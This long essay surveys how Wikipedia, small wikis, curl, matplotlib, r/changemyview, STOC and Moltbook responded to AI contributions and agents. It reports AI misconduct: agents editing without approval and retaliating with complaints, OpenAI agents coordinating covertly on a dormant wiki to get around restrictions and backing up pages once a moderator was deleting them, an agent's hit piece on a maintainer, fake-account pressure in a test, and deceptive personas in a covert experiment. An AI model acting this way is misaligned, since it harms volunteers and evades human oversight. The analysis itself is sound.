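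On 24 November 2025 English Wikipedia adopted a guideline, quoted by Willison (2025), that large language models (LLMs) "should not be used to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch". It didn't cover additions to existing articles, and Adair reports that many editors saw it as a placeholder. On 20 March 2026 they replaced it with a much broader rule: "the use of LLMs to generate or rewrite article content is prohibited". Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) gives the two exceptions:

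- **Copyediting.** Editors can ask a model to suggest basic corrections to their own writing and adopt some of them after checking, provided the model adds no content of its own.
- **Translation.** Editors can use a model to translate an article from another language edition.

According to the information page, the copyediting exception is narrow. Fixing punctuation or splitting a long sentence is allowed, but rephrasing a paragraph isn't. Editors can use a model to look for contradictions in a long article or to criticise a draft, because none of the model's text ends up in the encyclopedia. They shouldn't use a model to write discussion comments, and other editors may hide comments that a model obviously wrote.

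Emanuel Maiberg's news report, reprinted by The Living Library, gives the vote for the March rule as 40 to 2, which fits Adair's count of more than 40 participants. That is a small group to set a rule for the whole English edition, but they agreed on it after months of heated debate, so the rule probably surprised fewer editors than HagermanBot did.

Since then, Wikipedia has added software to help enforce the rule. In September 2026 English Wikipedia began filtering for citations that may come from a chatbot, and its visual editor began to warn people who paste text containing a chatbot's metadata. The other language editions got the paste warning on 8 October. The warning may well stop newcomers who have never heard of the rule, but it will do less about AI agents, which don't need to paste text.

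### TomWikiAssist

In the first week of March 2026, before the new rule, an account called TomWikiAssist began editing articles on AI safety and long-term forecasting. It also created several new ones, including one on Long Bets, a site for public wagers about the future. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* calls that article competent and good enough to pass a casual review. But volunteer patrollers check every new article, and on 6 March they recognised this one as AI-written.

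The account soon replied that it was an AI agent. It ran on Anthropic's model Claude, through a program called OpenClaw that lets a model act without step-by-step instructions. It then put a notice on its user page disclosing this and promising, "I take responsibility for verifying the accuracy and sourcing of all content I add." Under the bot policy, this promise should come from the operator, because the community cannot hold a program to it.

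An editor blocked the account. The reason was that it was running as a bot without approval, according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026). Blocked accounts can usually still write on their own discussion page, and a few days later the editor who had imposed the block asked there what the agent had been for. The agent answered at length and named a person as its operator. After another editor tried to shut it down, it posted a complaint that cited three of Wikipedia's rules on conduct:

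- **Civility.** The editor had called it a "clanker", an insulting word for a robot.
- **Harassment.** The editor had posted a string of characters meant to make agents that run on Claude stop working. The agent called this "targeted interference with a contributor's ability to participate".
- **Personal attacks.** Editors had asked who operated it, which the agent described as an attack on a private individual.

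The block prevented the agent from filing this complaint on the relevant noticeboard, so it asked any uninvolved editor to file it. Administrators then removed its access to the discussion page as well.

Accounts differ on whether the string of characters worked. The Wikipedian reports that the agent fell silent after the first attempt, on 6 March, but not after the second. An editor who read the agent's public code found that the operator had changed it between the two attempts. Gizmodo says simply that the string didn't work.

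After the block, the agent accepted on its blog that the decision was "fair", since it had not applied for approval. The post described the editors' questions as an interrogation and left out the agent's complaint against them. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes another post, in which the agent listed the articles it had written and added, "I chose them." On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, it also warned other agents about the string of characters.

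The operator was Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial firm Covexent. He told 404 Media that he had thought important subjects were missing from Wikipedia and that the agent could do a decent job of adding them. He considered the ban an overreaction and objected to attempts to shut the agent down and to identify him. He also said he "might have suggested" that the agent write about what had happened.

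That admission makes the blog posts poor evidence of what an agent does when left alone, and it is unclear whether he was also involved in the conduct complaint. Tawker's bot caused similar confusion when it "ran" for the Arbitration Committee in 2006, but in that case everybody knew which person to ask.

Part of the complaint would have deserved an answer if a person had made it, since Wikipedia expects its editors to be polite. The part about the operator was weak, because the bot policy requires every bot's user page to name its operator. The larger problem is that an agent can find the relevant rules and write a well-organised accusation in seconds, and volunteers then have to read it. On LambdaMOO, one newcomer obstructed the whole arbitration system by filing a case against every arbitrator. Wikipedia could avoid much of this problem, without first deciding whether a program can be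 insulted, by accepting complaints on an agent's behalf only from its operator.

### Speed, privacy and a less talkative agent

Editors had been discussing AI agents since mid-February, in a thread that eventually drew more than 140 comments. Some argued that the existing rule against "bot-like editing" already covered agents. Others replied that the rule is mostly about speed and volume, and an agent can edit as slowly as a person. The Wikipedian says TomWikiAssist did edit that slowly, although the agent's blog describes its editing as "at scale".

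Patrollers identified TomWikiAssist by its prose rather than its speed, and they were looking because it had created new articles. An agent that only edited existing articles would probably have gone unnoticed for longer. Once TomWikiAssist disclosed that it was an AI agent, the old requirement for bot approval was reason enough to block it. The bot policy could therefore deal with an agent that editors knew about, but it gave them little help in finding one.

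The rule against bot-like editing does little to stop a slow agent whose edits look reasonable, but the March rule partly makes up for this. According to the information page, editors who are certain or nearly certain that a model wrote something don't have to show what is wrong with it. Instead, anyone who wants to keep the text has to show that it complies with Wikipedia's policies. But editors still have to establish where the text came from, and according to the page, they very often can't be sure. They can be sure if, for example, the person admits when asked that a model wrote it, which is roughly what TomWikiAssist did.

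Privacy rules made it harder to find out who was responsible. Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing another editor's real identity. A human editor who posted Jacobs' name might have been punished, but here his own agent had posted it. The editors also couldn't know whether the name was right. A model can make up a name or give a real one that belongs to somebody else, and checking would have required the kind of investigation the rule is meant to prevent.

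The bot policy handles this reasonably by having operators give their Wikipedia account rather than their legal name. If the agent causes trouble, administrators can block both accounts without learning who the person is. However, like any ban, this only works on operators who have an account they would mind losing, and someone just trying out an agent may not have one.

On 19 March editors reported another suspected agent, HermeneuticMind. It had made AI-written edits to a range of articles, disguised where it was connecting from, and ignored warnings. The Wikipedian reports that it stopped when editors confronted it, and that they blocked it. There was no user-page notice, complaint or blog.

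HermeneuticMind was easier for editors to deal with because there was nobody to argue with, but they learned nothing about who had run it or why, or whether the operator had other accounts. TomWikiAssist took far more of their time, but they learned which model it ran on, what it was for and, eventually, who was behind it. Both accounts had the same outcome, so an operator who followed both cases would see no advantage in disclosure.

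We also know only about the agents that editors caught. One participant in the February thread was willing to bet that anybody there could build an agent that would edit Wikipedia undetected.

### OpenAI's agents on Wikimedia sites

On 5 October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation published a statement by Selena Deckelmann about agents that it believes OpenAI was operating. After reports that such agents had misused other websites, the Foundation had searched its own records for them. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes the findings at length:

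- **Edits.** Agents edited Wikimedia wikis without seeking the community's approval. Almost all of these were test edits in "sandboxes", pages set aside for practice, and none were on pages that ordinary readers see. A few changed the settings of a citation tool, which the Foundation believes may have been an attempt to misuse it.
- **A note-taking tool.** Agents tried to compromise a public note-taking tool that the Foundation hosts, and failed. Others wrote notes there about their own tasks, apparently without coordinating.
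- **Traffic.** Agents made millions of automated requests, downloaded millions of pages, and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to Wikidata, the database of facts that Wikipedia draws on.

The Foundation found no evidence that anybody had compromised its systems or data, but said the traffic "may have contributed" to a partial outage of Wikidata's query service in May. During the outage, half of external queries timed out and six servers returned data more than 20 hours old, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026), which cites the Foundation's incident report. Bots were already raising the Foundation's costs. In 2025 it reported that they had increased its bandwidth use by 50% since 2024.

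The direct damage to Wikipedia was therefore slight. The time it took to find out is a bigger worry. The outage was in May and the statement came in October, and the Foundation only began looking because of what had happened to other people's websites. The Foundation also concentrated on OpenAI, so its findings don't show how many agents other companies or private individuals were running.

The Foundation complained that AI companies leave the work of detecting and undoing such activity to volunteer editors and its own security staff. It asked that AI systems at least be easy for non-profit sites to identify, so the sites can choose how to deal with them. OpenAI didn't respond to questions from Greig (2026, in *Wikimedia Foundation*). Greig also reports that senators from both parties had suggested making AI companies liable for what their agents do.

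Jacobs sent his agent, TomWikiAssist, to edit Wikipedia and could have applied for approval first. But OpenAI has described its agents as behaving "unpredictably", and an operator can't ask permission for edits it doesn't expect. A better bot policy therefore wouldn't have helped. OpenAI would have had to monitor its agents, or the wikis would have needed a way to recognise them on arrival.

### DseWiki: a community that had mostly left

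Wikipedia at least had people watching. DseWiki is a German wiki for software developers, about 25 years old and largely inactive. Between May and July 2026, AI agents used it as a message board, trading answers to a timed test and discussing how to get past the restrictions on them. A team led by Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd pieced together what had happened, as ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports. Willison summarises their timeline:

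| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 May | Agents start posting lists of links |
| 2 June | A human moderator notices and cleans up what looks like spam |
| 16 June | Activity jumps, with about 13,000 edits over the next week |
| 19 June | Agents notice that a moderator is deleting pages and begin making backup copies |
| 22 June | Activity drops to zero, presumably because OpenAI shut the agents down |
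| 1–2 July | A last flurry of edits on a different topic |

Reuters reported a total of more than 15,000 edits. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, the researchers counted roughly 17,000 on DseWiki and about 18,000 posts across all the sites they examined.

The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* states that nobody noticed until late August, which is a little unfair to the moderator, who was deleting pages in June. But the moderator apparently took the edits for ordinary spam, and nothing suggests that anyone else was there to ask. At the peak, the agents averaged about 77 edits an hour, day and night. One volunteer can't keep up with that, and the wiki had no ClueBot NG to help.

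In Ostrom's terms, DseWiki still had open boundaries but had lost its monitors. Most wikis depend on open editing, which is reasonable while enough people read the changes. When those people leave, the software still accepts edits from anyone. A simple precaution would be to make a wiki read-only after, say, a year with hardly any human activity, and let anyone who wants to revive it ask the owner. This would barely affect the few remaining readers.

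Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how volunteer researchers soon found other sites besides DseWiki. One was a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had built, where agents made close to 30 edits between May and July, according to Fortune (2026). So few edits over that period would be easy to miss even on a site that somebody checks regularly.

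OpenAI acknowledged on 5 September that its agents had used wikis as message boards, and said such incidents called for more transparency (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026). Fortune (2026) notes that the company confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

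OpenAI has since begun a broader review of its agents' activity. Bot Mutiny reports that the review covers 50 petabytes of records and, by OpenAI's account, costs more than $500,000 a day, which no volunteer wiki could afford. If OpenAI did shut the agents down on 22 June, it could easily have e-mailed DseWiki's moderator that week, and other small sites might then have checked their own pages months earlier.

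### Should wikis admit agents that disclose themselves?

A wiki can try to exclude AI agents altogether, or admit those whose operators disclose them and accept conditions. The best argument for admitting them is that blocking every identified agent gives operators a reason to hide their agents. If disclosed agents were allowed to do some useful work, their operators would have something to lose by breaking the rules, and editors would know whom to contact.

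AI can also be useful to an encyclopedia. The Wikipedia editor Tilman Bayer asked OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking to look for errors in each day's featured article for a month. It flagged 56 possible errors, and Bayer confirmed 38, according to *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence*. That is an impressive result, because featured articles are supposed to be among Wikipedia's best. But Bayer didn't confirm the other 18, so somebody had to check the suggestions before changing anything. GPT-5 is an old model by now, and current ones would probably do better.

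Excluding AI can also harm people, because editors will sometimes mistake a person's writing for a model's. In a forum thread called *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, someone who has edited Wikipedia for 16 years says they were falsely accused of adding AI-written content to an article they had mostly written. They complained to the Arbitration Committee and the Foundation, so far without success. This is one person's side of the story, but a rule that depends on recognising AI writing is bound to lead to some false accusations.

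The main argument for excluding agents is the work of checking what they write. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* describes how Wiki Education, a non-profit that trains new editors, spot-checked their citations to make sure the sources existed. Wiki Education has also warned that AI-written text often makes claims that the cited sources don't support. This is worse than an invented reference, because an editor has to read the source to discover the problem. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the March rule, told Adair that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day" and so cause far more disruption than a person, even one using AI.

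Barkeep49, an influential editor, told Adair that it matters to Wikipedians that people write the articles, and hopes readers will come to see the advantage. Readers can already get a model's summary of a subject from a chatbot. An encyclopedia that people have written and argued over offers something different, which it would lose if agents did most of the writing, even if they were accurate.

Most arguments for admitting agents concern finding mistakes, and most arguments for excluding them concern writing articles, so a wiki could accept both. Jimmy Wales takes roughly this position in *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, cofounder says*. He thinks agents could alert editors to news they would otherwise miss, but he wouldn't let them edit directly. The March rule already allows this, because it restricts what goes into articles, not what editors read before they write. In June, The Signpost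 (2026) also covered a proposal to tag AI involvement, which would help editors decide what to check.

If Wikipedia decides to let agents edit directly, it will probably have to change how it approves them, because an agent may not keep behaving as it did in its trial. TomWikiAssist's operator changed its code within days, and switching models takes even less effort. Approval would therefore have to lapse whenever an operator changed the agent's model or instructions, and the volunteers in the Bot Approvals Group would have to repeat the trial.

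## How did software projects, forums and conferences respond to AI contributions?

Wikipedia's volunteers would need a lot of time to repeat an agent's trial whenever its operator changed the agent. Reviewers elsewhere have the same problem, because almost anybody can use AI to produce a plausible bug report, code change or mathematical proof in minutes, but an expert may still need hours to judge whether it is any good.

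The open-source program curl transfers data and has billions of installations. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that a team of seven received three or four reports of security flaws a week. Assessing one took anything from hours to several days and usually involved several people. During a bad week in October 2026, about ten reports arrived each day, according to Stenberg's newsletter, *Daniel's week, October 24, 2026*.

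Suppose each report takes four hours of the team's time in total:

| Reports a day | Hours of review a day | Share of each team member |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (September 2025) | 2 | 17 minutes |
| 2 | 8 | 1 hour 9 minutes |
| 10 (a bad week in October 2026) | 40 | 5 hours 43 minutes |

The four-hour figure is a guess, and the team can dismiss some reports much faster. But if each member can spare an hour a day, the team can handle fewer than two reports a day, while sending ten reports takes little more effort than sending one.

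### curl: from false reports to true ones

For years curl ran a bug bounty that paid people who found real security flaws. Finding a flaw used to take days of skilled work, and few people would spend that long on a report that was likely to be rejected. Once a model could write a report in minutes, even a small chance of a reward made it worth submitting one.

Many of the resulting reports were made up. In the slides for his talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg debunks one that described a nonexistent function and a crash that never happened. The share of reports that described a real vulnerability fell from more than 15% to less than 5%, according to a Russian news item, *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026).

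According to LWN, a news site about Linux, Stenberg tried milder measures first. He made people declare whether they had used AI in their reports, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned people who sent AI-written reports, but they could open new accounts the next day. Shaming them in public helped a little. In January 2026 seven reports arrived within 16 hours, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project*, and curl ended the bounty at the end of the month.

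False reports became rare, but reports kept arriving in large numbers. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg explains that he no longer calls AI-written reports "slop" because they are now typically correct, though much too wordy. This made the workload worse in one respect, because a good report takes longer to assess than an obviously false one. The models find real bugs but are often wrong about whether a bug endangers anyone, and people running the same tools report the same bugs.

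We can't tell how much ending the bounty contributed, since the models were improving during the same months. But the number of reports grew without any reward, so money was not the only reason people sent them.

The maintainers then began to protect their time. They accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026, although Stenberg acknowledged that attackers probably wouldn't stop for the month. Since 26 October they have handled reports of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess them. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) describes this as a survival strategy for maintainers who are close to their limit. Attackers can read the public reports too, but in recent years the team has been able to quickly rate more than 90% of submissions below high severity.

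On 5 November curl received a single e-mail listing 45 claimed vulnerabilities. It came from OSS-Scanner, an Anthropic service that curl had asked to join. Anthropic rated one vulnerability as medium severity and the other 44 as low, according to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026). At four hours each, they would take the team 180 hours, or about 26 hours per person. However, the e-mail included a way to reproduce each flaw and, in many cases, a suggested repair. This is fairer than simply reporting a problem, because the sender does some of the maintainers' work. Stenberg also thought somebody else would probably have found the same flaws.

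### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. Like TomWikiAssist on Wikipedia, the agent ran on OpenClaw. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change because matplotlib requires a human who can show that they understand any new code.

The agent looked up Shambaugh's past contributions and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice, of insecurity, and of trying to "protect his little fiefdom". Shambaugh replied with *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, which the AI Incident Database (2026) reproduces. The agent apologised and kept sending code to other projects.

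Many readers wondered why the maintainers hadn't accepted the code if it was good. Shambaugh answered in a follow-up post that the project had reserved this task for beginners. Describing the problem and measuring the possible gain had taken him longer than fixing it would have. The effort was worthwhile if it taught somebody who might stay and eventually review other people's code, but if an agent completed the task, no beginner could learn from it. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to include anyway.

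Shambaugh estimated that a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where somebody had linked directly to its post. This is one person's rough count, but it suggests the attack persuaded some people. The technology site Ars Technica then published an article that attributed AI-invented quotations to Shambaugh, and had to withdraw it.

The operator eventually came forward anonymously. In a statement that Longterm Wiki (2026) preserves in part, they called the agent a "social experiment". They had told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. When it mentioned a comment from a maintainer, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand, but left the agent running for six more days.

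An anonymous operator has an obvious reason to deny responsibility. Actuarial Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* reports that the agent's account had been active for 59 hours without a break, so a person probably wasn't directing every step, though the operator could still have given one instruction to retaliate. Either way, matplotlib's maintainers had nobody they could sanction. The operator had also switched between models from several companies, and none of those companies could see everything the agent did.

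In a 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a model used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a real project. This case and the campaign against the maintainer of xz suggest that projects need to protect reviewers from pressure as well as overwork. For example, a project could let maintainers reject code under a shared account, so that an angry contributor has no individual to attack.

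### New rules for contributors

matplotlib's rule makes a person responsible for the code, whatever tools they used. It works only if the maintainers can tell whether that person understands what they submitted. Stenberg sees many contributors paste long AI-generated explanations when the maintainers ask them something, and suspects that some don't understand the code their agent wrote for them. Written questions are a weak test, since the agent can answer those as well.

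curl limits each contributor to two open pull requests, which are proposals to change the code. The limit applies whether or not someone used AI, so the maintainers don't have to prove anything, and an honest contributor loses only some time. But somebody with several accounts can get around it, as the reporters whom Stenberg banned did.

Some projects ask existing members to vouch for newcomers. In February 2026 the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto released Vouch, a tool that lets a project refuse code from anyone whom a trusted member hasn't approved. Members can also denounce people, and projects can share their lists. This saves a lot of review time if most unwanted code comes from strangers. But as Douceur warned, a few false members can vouch for many more. Shared lists increase this risk, because one project's mistake can spread to the others that use its list. Vouching also wouldn't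 have stopped Jia Tan, because xz's maintainer trusted that contributor.

There is little evidence about how well any of these rules work. The clearest result is that curl's disclosure form failed within a few reports, because admitting to AI use could only hurt the person submitting the report.

### The covert experiment on r/changemyview

Discussion forums also have trouble judging AI contributions, but there the harm may come from good comments. On the subreddit r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes their mind, they award its author a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used more than a dozen accounts to post over 1,700 AI-written comments there. They did not tell the members or moderators, although the forum's rules forbid undisclosed AI comments.

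The researchers compared three ways of writing a reply:

- A generic version gave the model only the text of the post.
- A personalised version also gave it the poster's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from their past comments.
- A third version used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas.

A researcher checked each comment before posting it. In their draft paper, the researchers reported that the generic comments earned a delta 17% of the time, the personalised ones 18% and the third version 9%, compared with about 3% for ordinary users. The comparison with ordinary users is the weakest of these findings, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people and models to posts. The generic and personalised comments did almost equally well, which suggests that the personal information hardly helped.

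The researchers told the moderators only after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April 2025. Many members were furious, particularly about the personal histories the model had invented. One account had posed as a survivor of rape, another as a trauma counsellor, and another as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to block publication. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter ethical review, and the researchers decided not to publish.

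All of these sanctions depended on the researchers having written to the moderators and identified themselves, which an operator trying to influence an election wouldn't have done. The moderators could have banned the accounts, but this would have achieved nothing because the experiment was over.

According to the draft, no user ever voiced a suspicion that the comments came from AI. There are several likely reasons:

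- The experiment was small. It averaged about 15 comments a day on a forum with millions of members, so nobody would have noticed a change in volume.
- Polished, well-organised arguments are what the forum asks for, and the researchers had screened out anything that looked wrong.
- Readers judge one comment at a time. Somebody who read through an account's whole history might have become suspicious, but they would have needed a reason to look.
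- The forum forbids accusing others of arguing in bad faith and asks members to report their suspicions privately. Some people may therefore have had doubts and kept quiet.

The last reason makes the draft's finding less striking than it looks. It also shows that a sensible rule for polite debate can make covert accounts harder to find.

More rules about AI wouldn't have solved this. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 popular social media platforms between April and June 2025 and found that just over two thirds had explicit policies on such content. Most of these applied existing content rules to it or dealt with disclosure. r/changemyview already required disclosure, and the researchers ignored the requirement. The forum could have searched for linked accounts or asked members to verify that they were people, but many members use pseudonyms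 there to test opinions they wouldn't defend under their own names.

### STOC's limits on papers

A committee chooses the papers for the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), where researchers in theoretical computer science publish much of their best work. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* warns that people can now use AI to solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the answer, so a paper may be correct even though its author can't explain it.

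For its 2027 meeting STOC adopted several experimental rules:

- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
- Authors must be human, and their names appear on the paper. STOC had hidden names from reviewers since 2023.
- Submissions are public.
- An author must record a talk of 20 to 30 minutes explaining the work. AI may help with the slides but can't give the talk.
- Authors and reviewers may use language models if they disclose it.

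The organisers cited volume, quality and the danger of talks by speakers who couldn't answer basic questions. The concern about volume was well founded. STOC had received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. Submissions to two similar conferences, SODA and ITCS, had just risen by 50% and 66%, and those to the machine-learning conference ICLR had tripled to 60,000. The organisers expected between 1,200 and 1,600 papers, or perhaps many more without new rules.

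Even with the rules, STOC received more submissions than that, with 1,665 on its public list in November 2026. The final number may be lower, because STOC treats a paper without a video as withdrawn, and the deadline for videos had not yet passed. If each paper gets three reviews, each of the committee's 99 members is responsible for about 50, compared with about 24 for 800 papers, though outside reviewers do some of them.

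The limit of five may have prevented a larger increase. One author's name appears on five entries in a row, so the limit probably stopped a few people from submitting more. But 333 people writing alone could submit 1,665 papers without exceeding it. If the increase comes from many researchers each writing one or two more papers, a limit would have to be much lower to have much effect.

The organisers expected many more mediocre papers, but the number of submissions doesn't show whether they were right. Authors learn the committee's decisions on 1 February 2027, but an acceptance rate would also be hard to interpret, because a conference with a fixed number of places has to reject good papers when it receives more than it can accept.

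The video requirement is the most interesting rule because it makes submitting more work. Preparing a clear talk takes at least several hours for someone who understands the paper, and much longer for someone who doesn't. Watching all 1,665 videos would take between 555 and 833 hours, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* don't require reviewers to watch any. They do allow a reviewer to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. This is hard to reconcile with the STOC call for papers, which made the written paper the main object of review. But allowing such rejections could save reviewers a lot of time, since a few minutes may be enough to recognise a speaker who doesn't understand the paper.

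These rules could also be unfair. In Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow worries that videos will disadvantage non-native English speakers and increase unconscious bias. He also points out that the limit of five may hurt students whose adviser has many projects. Publishing names creates a similar problem. In an experiment at another computing conference, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) found that reviewers who could see the authors' names favoured famous researchers and prestigious institutions.

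Requiring authors to disclose AI use is controversial. Gasarch (2026), in *What is the points of AI-disclosure?*, understands that STOC won't hold AI use against anyone, which removes the reason to lie, but asks what reviewers should do with the information. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants journals and conferences to require detailed statements. The essay begins with its own statement, which says that a model helped check facts and compile the bibliography but wrote none of the text. That suggests an answer to Gasarch's question, because readers now know to check the references more carefully. But a conference has to keep its promise not to punish disclosure, or authors will hide their AI use, as curl's reporters did.

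Authors had little say in these rules. The committee voted on them, and the body that oversees STOC approved them. FOCS, the field's other leading conference, is asking its whole community about changes for 2027, but Rabani, Canetti and Servedio (2026) say in *FOCS community survey* that the answers aren't binding. The survey therefore gives the community what Frey and Schneider call affective voice.

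### What do the responses ration?

Each of these communities has too little expert time, so each has to restrict something:

| What the rule rations | Examples | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Vouch; matplotlib's requirement for a human who understands the code | Keeps out capable strangers |
| Volume | Two open pull requests at curl; five papers at STOC | Fails if one person can use several names, or if many people each add a little |
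| Anonymity | Named authors at STOC | Exposes people to bias and retaliation |
| Reviewers' attention | curl's month without reports; rejection at STOC for a poor talk | Good contributions wait or get lost |

Research venues have similarly limited how much each person can submit. Researchers post papers on arXiv, a public server, before or instead of publishing them in journals. Its submissions doubled in two years (Gault 2026), and it now accepts only two a month from each author (Gooding 2026). CVPR, a large conference on computer vision, allows each author 25 papers, but only one whose authors all lack the publication record to serve as a reviewer (CVPR's author guidelines for 2027). The second limit at least ties how much work authors can create for reviewers to whether they can do some of it.

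Limits on contributions per person work better when a second identity is hard to get. A programmer can open a second account with just an e-mail address, but a STOC author would need another person willing to appear on video. This is one of STOC's reasons for giving up anonymity. A forum such as r/changemyview can't easily give up anonymity without losing the members who need pseudonyms, so personhood credentials might suit it better.

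Rationing attention works even when nobody knows who or what produced a contribution, though it is safe only when ignoring a contribution does no harm. If STOC overlooks a good theorem, its author can submit it elsewhere, but a flaw that curl ignores remains in billions of installations.

A community can also make contributions less rewarding, as curl did when it stopped paying for reports. Universities could do this for papers. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes a proposal from a group of theorists that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, plus any number of earlier ones, and test more thoroughly whether the candidate understands them. A fourth recent paper would then do little to help a candidate get a job. This could reduce submissions to every conference and to arXiv at once, but only if most departments adopted it, and Fortnow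 notes that even colleagues in computer science too often just count papers.

Newcomers bear much of the burden of these rules. A stranger may have nobody to vouch for them, a student may lose a place among an adviser's five papers, and a first-time author at CVPR may get only one submission. Established contributors already have the connections and the record that the rules require. Projects can accept this for a while, but today's newcomers are the people who would review contributions in five or ten years. Shambaugh spent more time preparing a task for a beginner than he would have spent writing the code himself, and a maintainer sorting through ten reports a day is unlikely to prepare another such task.

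## Do AI agents make and enforce rules among themselves?

In all of these communities, people made the rules and AI agents followed or evaded them. Moltbook, a discussion site that opened on 28 January 2026, officially lets only agents post, while people watch. It is hard to learn much from it about whether agents make and enforce their own rules, because people and the site's instructions influenced so much of what the agents did.

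### How Moltbook worked

To send an agent to Moltbook, its owner gave it the address of an instruction file on the site. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), the agent then registered itself, and its owner confirmed the registration by e-mail and with a post on X. From early February, the agent fetched a checklist from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and worked through it, reading new posts and perhaps writing a comment or a post. Agents typically ran on OpenClaw, as did TomWikiAssist, which also posted on Moltbook.

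The site copied Reddit's design. Agents could start communities, called submolts, and vote posts and comments up or down, and each agent had a karma score, as on Slashdot. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the site had over 2.6 million registered agents by 12 February. Most of them did nothing visible. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts from the site's first 40 days, which came from only about 121,000 agents, less than 5% of the registered total.

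Each owner could also use a file to tell the agent who it was, what interested it and how to behave. Some of the "agents" may have been people. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) points out that a person could pass the site's entry test by hand and post through an agent's account. It also cites an estimate that most active accounts may have involved human influence.

When one agent tells another to stay on topic, the rule may have come from people. The agent's owner may have asked it to care about this, or it may be following Moltbook's files, which included advice to correct bad posts and welcome newcomers. The model may also be imitating the Reddit threads in its training data. A rule that came from people can still work, but it doesn't show that agents make rules when left to themselves.

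### Shared norms or repeated templates?

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) reached the more hopeful conclusion in *MoltNet*. They examined the 189 submolts that had at least 100 posts by the end of February. A program grouped similar posts within each submolt, and a language model read the ten most typical posts in each group and judged whether they followed a clear norm. In 130 submolts (68.8%), the model judged that at least one group did.

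This measures how alike the posts are, which isn't quite the same as having a norm. Wikipedia's editors sign their comments because others expect it and will object if they don't. Posts can look alike without any such expectation if one agent wrote them all or many owners copied the same instructions.

About 57% of all posts were short, machine-readable messages for creating or trading tokens in a system called mbc-20. Feng and colleagues used these messages to test the language model, which identified them almost perfectly. In an extreme case, the study counted a submolt full of near-identical token messages as having a norm, and counted the same messages as violations when they appeared in other submolts.

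Zerhoudi and colleagues looked at subject matter instead and found that only 12 of the 863 submolts with enough posts to analyse kept to a subject. The travel submolt had no posts about travel, and the chess submolt covered many subjects but not chess. The two results are compatible, because posts can share a format without sharing a topic, but staying on topic is the most basic rule of nearly every forum on Reddit.

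Zerhoudi and colleagues also used a program to classify how comments related to the posts they answered. It labeled 64.6% of comments as having no argumentative link to the post, 34% as supporting it, and only 0.01% as disagreeing. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem because the program was trained on human debates and may misread agents. The "no link" group would also include friendly greetings, and the study gives no figures for Reddit from the same program.

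The other measures are easier to compare with human sites. Only 8.6% of Moltbook authors whose posts received comments ever commented in their own threads, whereas Reddit authors comment in roughly 30% to 40% of their own threads. When one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated in about 3% of cases. Feng and colleagues found almost the same rate, so in both studies Moltbook's agents rarely had conversations.

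### Does complaining count as enforcement?

The best evidence that agents defended their communities is their response to the token messages. Feng and colleagues found these messages in 47 of the 160 submolts they identified as unrelated to cryptocurrency. Of the 886 ordinary posts they found discussing the messages, 305 were complaints, such as "every other post is mbc-20 mint spam — zero actual conversations". Agents complained in 21 of the 47 affected submolts and in 30 that the messages hadn't reached.

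Feng and colleagues call these complaints enforcement. A complaint can be a sanction, and on Usenet it was often the strongest one available. But it only works if the offender reads it and cares, or if it leads somebody else to act. The complaints in this study were separate posts, not replies to the offenders. Most authors on Moltbook never returned even to their own threads, and a program that produces token messages doesn't need to read complaints about them. The site also had around 600,000 token messages, so 305 complaints were unlikely to make much difference.

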